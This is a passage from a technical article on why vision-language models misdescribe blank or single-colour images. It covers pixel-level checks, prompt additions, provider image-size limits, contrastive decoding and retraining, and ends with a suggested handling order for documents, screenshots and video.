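Edge strength, the difference between neighbouring pixels, has a similar weakness if the program averages it over the page. Counting strong edges works better. In the example, noise produces differences with a standard deviation of 4.2, while a sharp letter edge produces a difference of about 30. With a threshold of 25, noise would produce a false edge on roughly one blank page in thirty. But a scanner's blur can spread a step of 30 levels over two or three pixels, leaving differences of 10 or 15, which fall below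 the threshold, and gradual shading has no strong edges.

Averaging over small areas avoids much of this trouble. In a tile of 20 by 20 pixels, the noise shifts the average by only about 3/√400 = 0.15 levels. A faint digit with 80 ink pixels lowers the average by 6 levels if it lies within one tile. If the digit is split across four tiles, the average of at least one still drops by at least 1.5 levels, ten times the noise.

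This arithmetic assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent. Paper grain and uneven lighting affect neighbouring pixels together, so the limit should come from scans of real blank sheets on the same machine. Print showing through from the back of the sheet remains a problem because all these checks treat it as faint text.

### Passing the colour as text

Any pixel in a flat image gives the exact colour, so a program can read one and either answer a colour question itself or add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Every pixel of the attached image is (255, 0, 0), pure red." The colour then reaches the language model as words, so the encoder can't lose it. Code can also convert the colour to HEX or HSV, which the models tested in ColorBench often got wrong.

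A sentence describing the image has to be in the prompt. Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI says its models don't process original file names or metadata, so naming the file "red.png" doesn't help.

No known study measures how often a model contradicts a colour description supplied by a program. The model may also repeat a description that is wrong. For instance, a program that reports the average colour of a black and white checkerboard will describe a grey that appears nowhere in the picture. A program should report a single colour only after the range check confirms there is only one.

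Some models can run code on an image themselves. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* describes a model that runs Python as it analyses an image, and Google claims this grounds the final answer in "pixel-perfect understanding". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* reports Google's figure of a 5 to 10 per cent improvement on benchmarks. Google's *Agentic vision*, a guide to its Gemini Robotics ER models, gives examples such as reading instruments, measuring fluids and inspecting circuit boards.

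Using code to zoom in on a flat red square produces another red square, which has to pass through the same encoder. Code that prints the smallest and largest channel values avoids the encoder because it returns numbers as text. The model still has to run that code, and it may never do so if it immediately describes a dog. The Decoder notes that image rotation and visual mathematics still needed explicit instructions, so the prompt should probably ask for the pixel values too. This takes extra time and tokens, and a developer who controls the program can get the same numbers beforehand with less overhead.

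### What the providers document

The image guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention blank or single-colour images among their models' limitations, though OpenAI lists colours among the things users can ask about. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* warns that Gemini might hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or extremely low-resolution images. Google's *Media resolution* explains how many tokens its newer models use for each image.

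| | Claude, newer models | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider measures an image | Patches of 28 by 28 pixels | Patches of 32 by 32 pixels | A token budget per image |
| Default cost of a 1920 by 1080 picture | 2,691 tokens | 2,448 tokens | About 1,120 tokens |
| Coarsest setting | None | Fits within 512 by 512 pixels | 280 tokens |
| Upper limit | 4,784 patches, then shrinks the image | 30,000 patches, then rejects it | 2,240 tokens |
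| Difficult images that the provider names | Low-quality, rotated or under 200 pixels | Small text, rotated images, graphs with varying colours or line styles | Low-quality, rotated or extremely low-resolution |

A low-resolution setting preserves the colour of a flat image but can fade fine detail in a near-flat one. OpenAI's low setting would shrink the A4 scan to about 362 by 512 pixels. If the resizing averages the pixels evenly, a line one pixel thick and 30 levels darker than the paper would become only about 6.6 levels darker.

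Claude would also shrink that scan slightly, because it takes up 60 × 84 = 5,040 patches. Developers can mark an image so that Anthropic's API rejects it instead of shrinking it. This ensures that any image the model receives is the size their program checked.

File formats can also create flat images. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated GIF, so an animation that fades in from black reaches it as a black image.

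Google's *Image understanding*, part of its Gemini API documentation, recommends placing the text before a single image in a prompt, while Google Cloud's guide recommends placing the image first. Poznanski and colleagues found that using one order in training and the other in operation hurt olmOCR's performance. Once they made the order consistent, reversing it made no meaningful difference. This result concerns only olmOCR, so Gemini users would have to test both orders.

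### Borders, swatches and shifted grids

A developer could also change the picture before sending it. Adding a border gives the encoder an edge to process, and adding a row of reference swatches lets the model name the colour by matching it to a swatch. No known study tests either method on flat images, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Printed digits helped models read Levental's grids, but CLIP tends to overlook white, grey and black beside a brighter colour, so a red border could make a white page harder to identify. Labels on the swatches could also mislead a model, because CLIP's answer often matches a printed word rather than the colour around it.

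There is also little reason to use swatches in a deployed system, because a program that can draw a matching swatch can already read the pixel's colour and put it in the prompt. Borders and swatches are more useful for diagnosing what changes the model's answer.

Shifting the patch grid can change the result only for patterns, because a flat image is identical after the shift. Claude pads images on the right and bottom, so adding 14 pixels at the left and top moves the contents by half a patch. Half a patch is 16 pixels on OpenAI's patch-based models. Google's guides don't give a patch size for Gemini.

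Anthropic advises developers who need coordinates not to add padding. A strip at the left and top would shift every coordinate the model returns. The extra pixels can also trigger resizing. On Anthropic's standard tier, a 1092 by 1092 picture uses 1,521 of the 1,568 tokens allowed. Adding 14 pixels to the width and height raises this to 1,600, so Claude shrinks the whole picture.

Enlarging a tiny flat image is a better-supported workaround, because Anthropic warns about images under 200 pixels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI enlarges small images itself. A 224-pixel square divides exactly into whole patches for both companies, and enlarging a flat colour loses no information. At that size, Anthropic's one-pixel red sample would fill 64 patches instead of a corner of one.

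### Letting the model answer "blank"

One sentence added to the prompt can tell the model that "blank" is an acceptable answer. Results from Miah and colleagues suggest that this can help, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly labelled many black images once the prompt asked for a label. But an instruction alone is not a dependable repair, because most models in the example from Gardella and colleagues invented text even though the prompt told them to mark illegible passages.

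Training can make the option more reliable. The simplest method is to include blank pages in the training data, as the olmOCR developers eventually did. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and rewarded a model for leaving unreadable characters blank. For example, if the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered but recognisable and the "ti" is completely hidden, the model should keep the "e" and replace the "ti" with a space.

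Their reward is based on text similarity:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If the correct text and the model's output are both empty, the score is 1 by definition. If the correct text is empty but the output has 500 characters, the edit distance is 500, so the score is 0. This scoring rule would suit blank pages well, although He and colleagues used it for damaged text on documents such as identity cards and receipts.

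Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. On their benchmark of 400 test items, the average score was 52.20 after the first stage and 58.05 after the second, compared with 30.21 for GPT-4o. Scores on ordinary text recognition stayed about the same as the original model's. The score on unclear characters was 61.34 when the reward covered every kind of character, but 44.15 when it counted only legible ones.

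The lead over GPT-4o probably overstates the difference in reading ability, because He and colleagues trained their model on the kinds of damage and the answer format that the test uses. The gain over the original model is also uncertain, because they report identical scores for the small Qwen2.5-VL model and the 72-billion-parameter version, and at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. Still, the study shows that a model can learn to leave gaps without becoming much worse at reading.

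### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the system chooses each word. It runs the model once with the image and once with a contrast input that should bring out the language prior. It then combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores for the possible next tokens:

z = (1 + a) z_image − a z_contrast

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that z_image is the sum of a prior p and the image's contribution i, while the contrast run gives the prior alone. Then

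z = (1 + a)(p + i) − a p = p + (1 + a) i

and the method has made the image's contribution 1 + a times as large. In the earlier example of the grey square and the question "What animal is this?", the prior for "dog" was 2, the prior for "no animal" was 0, and the image added 1 to "no animal". Any a above 1 would make "no animal" the winner.

The correction fails if the contrast input is a blank grey image and the user's picture is that same image. Both runs then give identical logits, so

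z = (1 + a) z_image − a z_image = z_image

The result equals the original logits for every value of a, so "dog" remains the top answer. If the user sends a black picture and the contrast picture is grey, the terms don't cancel exactly. But both pictures are equally strong evidence against a dog, so the remaining difference is mostly between black and grey, and it might improve the colour name without removing "dog".

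Contrastive decoding usually includes a plausibility constraint. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a cut-off at a fraction β of the most likely token's probability. The constraint still applies when the logits cancel. In the example, "no animal" is only 0.37 times as likely as "dog", so a β of 0.4 would rule out the correct answer.

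Some versions use something other than a blank image for contrast. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the user's picture for the second run, so the two runs differ even when the picture is flat. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that a noisy image sometimes fails to induce hallucinations, in which case subtracting its logits may lower the probability of the right answer. Self-introspective decoding keeps the picture but gives the second run only the image tokens that seem least important. All the patches in a flat image have the same colour, so dropping the other tokens may change very little.

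*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses an entirely different image, assuming that language priors stay the same across images. This avoids the exact cancellation, and so would a second run with no image. Either method could in principle work on a flat picture, but no known study has tested this.

The evidence from photographs gives little reason to expect much from decoding corrections. Bendre and colleagues took questions to which a model had answered "yes" and checked whether the correction pushed harder against the false answers than the true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, visual contrastive decoding scored 0.523, which isn't clearly different from chance. Self-introspective decoding scored 0.691, but on average it strengthened the false "yes" answers as well as the true ones. Replacing the correction with random noise of similar size worked at least as well.

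They attribute most of the improvement in captions to the plausibility constraint, which makes the system choose the most likely word more often. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called the improvements on POPE misleading.

The method also requires more computation. *YARD* (2026) notes that versions which alter the input need two largely independent runs of the model. *ClearSight* (2025) found that visual contrastive decoding almost doubled running time. It raised scores by 4 per cent on POPE, but lowered them by 5 per cent on the question set ScienceQA and by 45 per cent on the captioning benchmark NoCaps. The developer also needs the raw logits from both runs, which a closed API may not provide.

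### Retraining or replacing the encoder

A developer who replaces the encoder has to retrain at least the projection, and usually the language model too, because the new encoder produces different vectors. Replacing it makes sense only if a sound probe can't recover the colour from the current encoder's output.

If the probe fails, further training of the existing encoder may be enough. The *Grid2Matrix* probes showed that Alibaba's training made SigLIP 2 much better at preserving dense grids of coloured cells. Registers, denoisers and ALiBi reduce particular artefacts in patch tokens, but no known test shows that they reduce misreports of flat-colour images.

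If the probe succeeds, the developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train the rest of the model. A short script can generate any number of flat images with exact labels. The training set should also include near-flat images with faint text or lines, because a model trained only on perfect blanks might learn to answer "blank" whenever a page is pale.

### A suggested order for three uses

The order below is a judgement from the evidence and has not been tested as a procedure. In all three cases, pixel checks come first because they take little compute and their errors are easy to measure. Contrastive decoding and a new encoder come last, if they are used at all.

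For document reading, the program should first return empty text for any page that is exactly one colour, then check scans tile by tile. It should send doubtful pages to the model at high resolution and allow "blank" as an answer. Google recommends its medium resolution setting for standard PDFs because quality usually stops improving there, but a page with one faint line is not a standard PDF.

The program can then compare the length of the transcript with the number of ink pixels on the page. Characters in the A4 example averaged about 80 ink pixels each, so a 500-character transcript should correspond to roughly 40,000. If the page has only 300, the model almost certainly invented the text. Developers who train their own model should add blank and nearly blank pages to the training data before trying anything more complex.

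When a screen-using agent receives a flat screenshot, it is more likely to be a failed capture than a real screen. The program should wait briefly and take another. If that one is also flat, the program should tell the model in text that the screen is uniformly black or white, and block any clicks based on the image. For computer use, OpenAI recommends its "original" image setting and Google recommends "ultra_high". Anthropic's API rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so the program has to resize them and can check for flat images at the same step. Adding borders to screenshots is a poor choice because it shifts the coordinates of buttons.

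In video, compression often leaves small variations in a black frame, so the check needs a tolerance of a few levels. The program can replace a flat frame with a nearby one that has content and give the model the start and end times of the dark stretch as text. Deleting the frame without a note could hide a fade or a covered camera that the user is asking about. Token use matters less than it does for screenshots, because Gemini uses about 70 tokens per frame by default. Dark scenes also need more care than white pages, because a small light can be the only content. If a distant lamp covers 20 pixels of an otherwise black frame, the average brightness hardly changes, but the program can detect the lamp from the range of pixel values.
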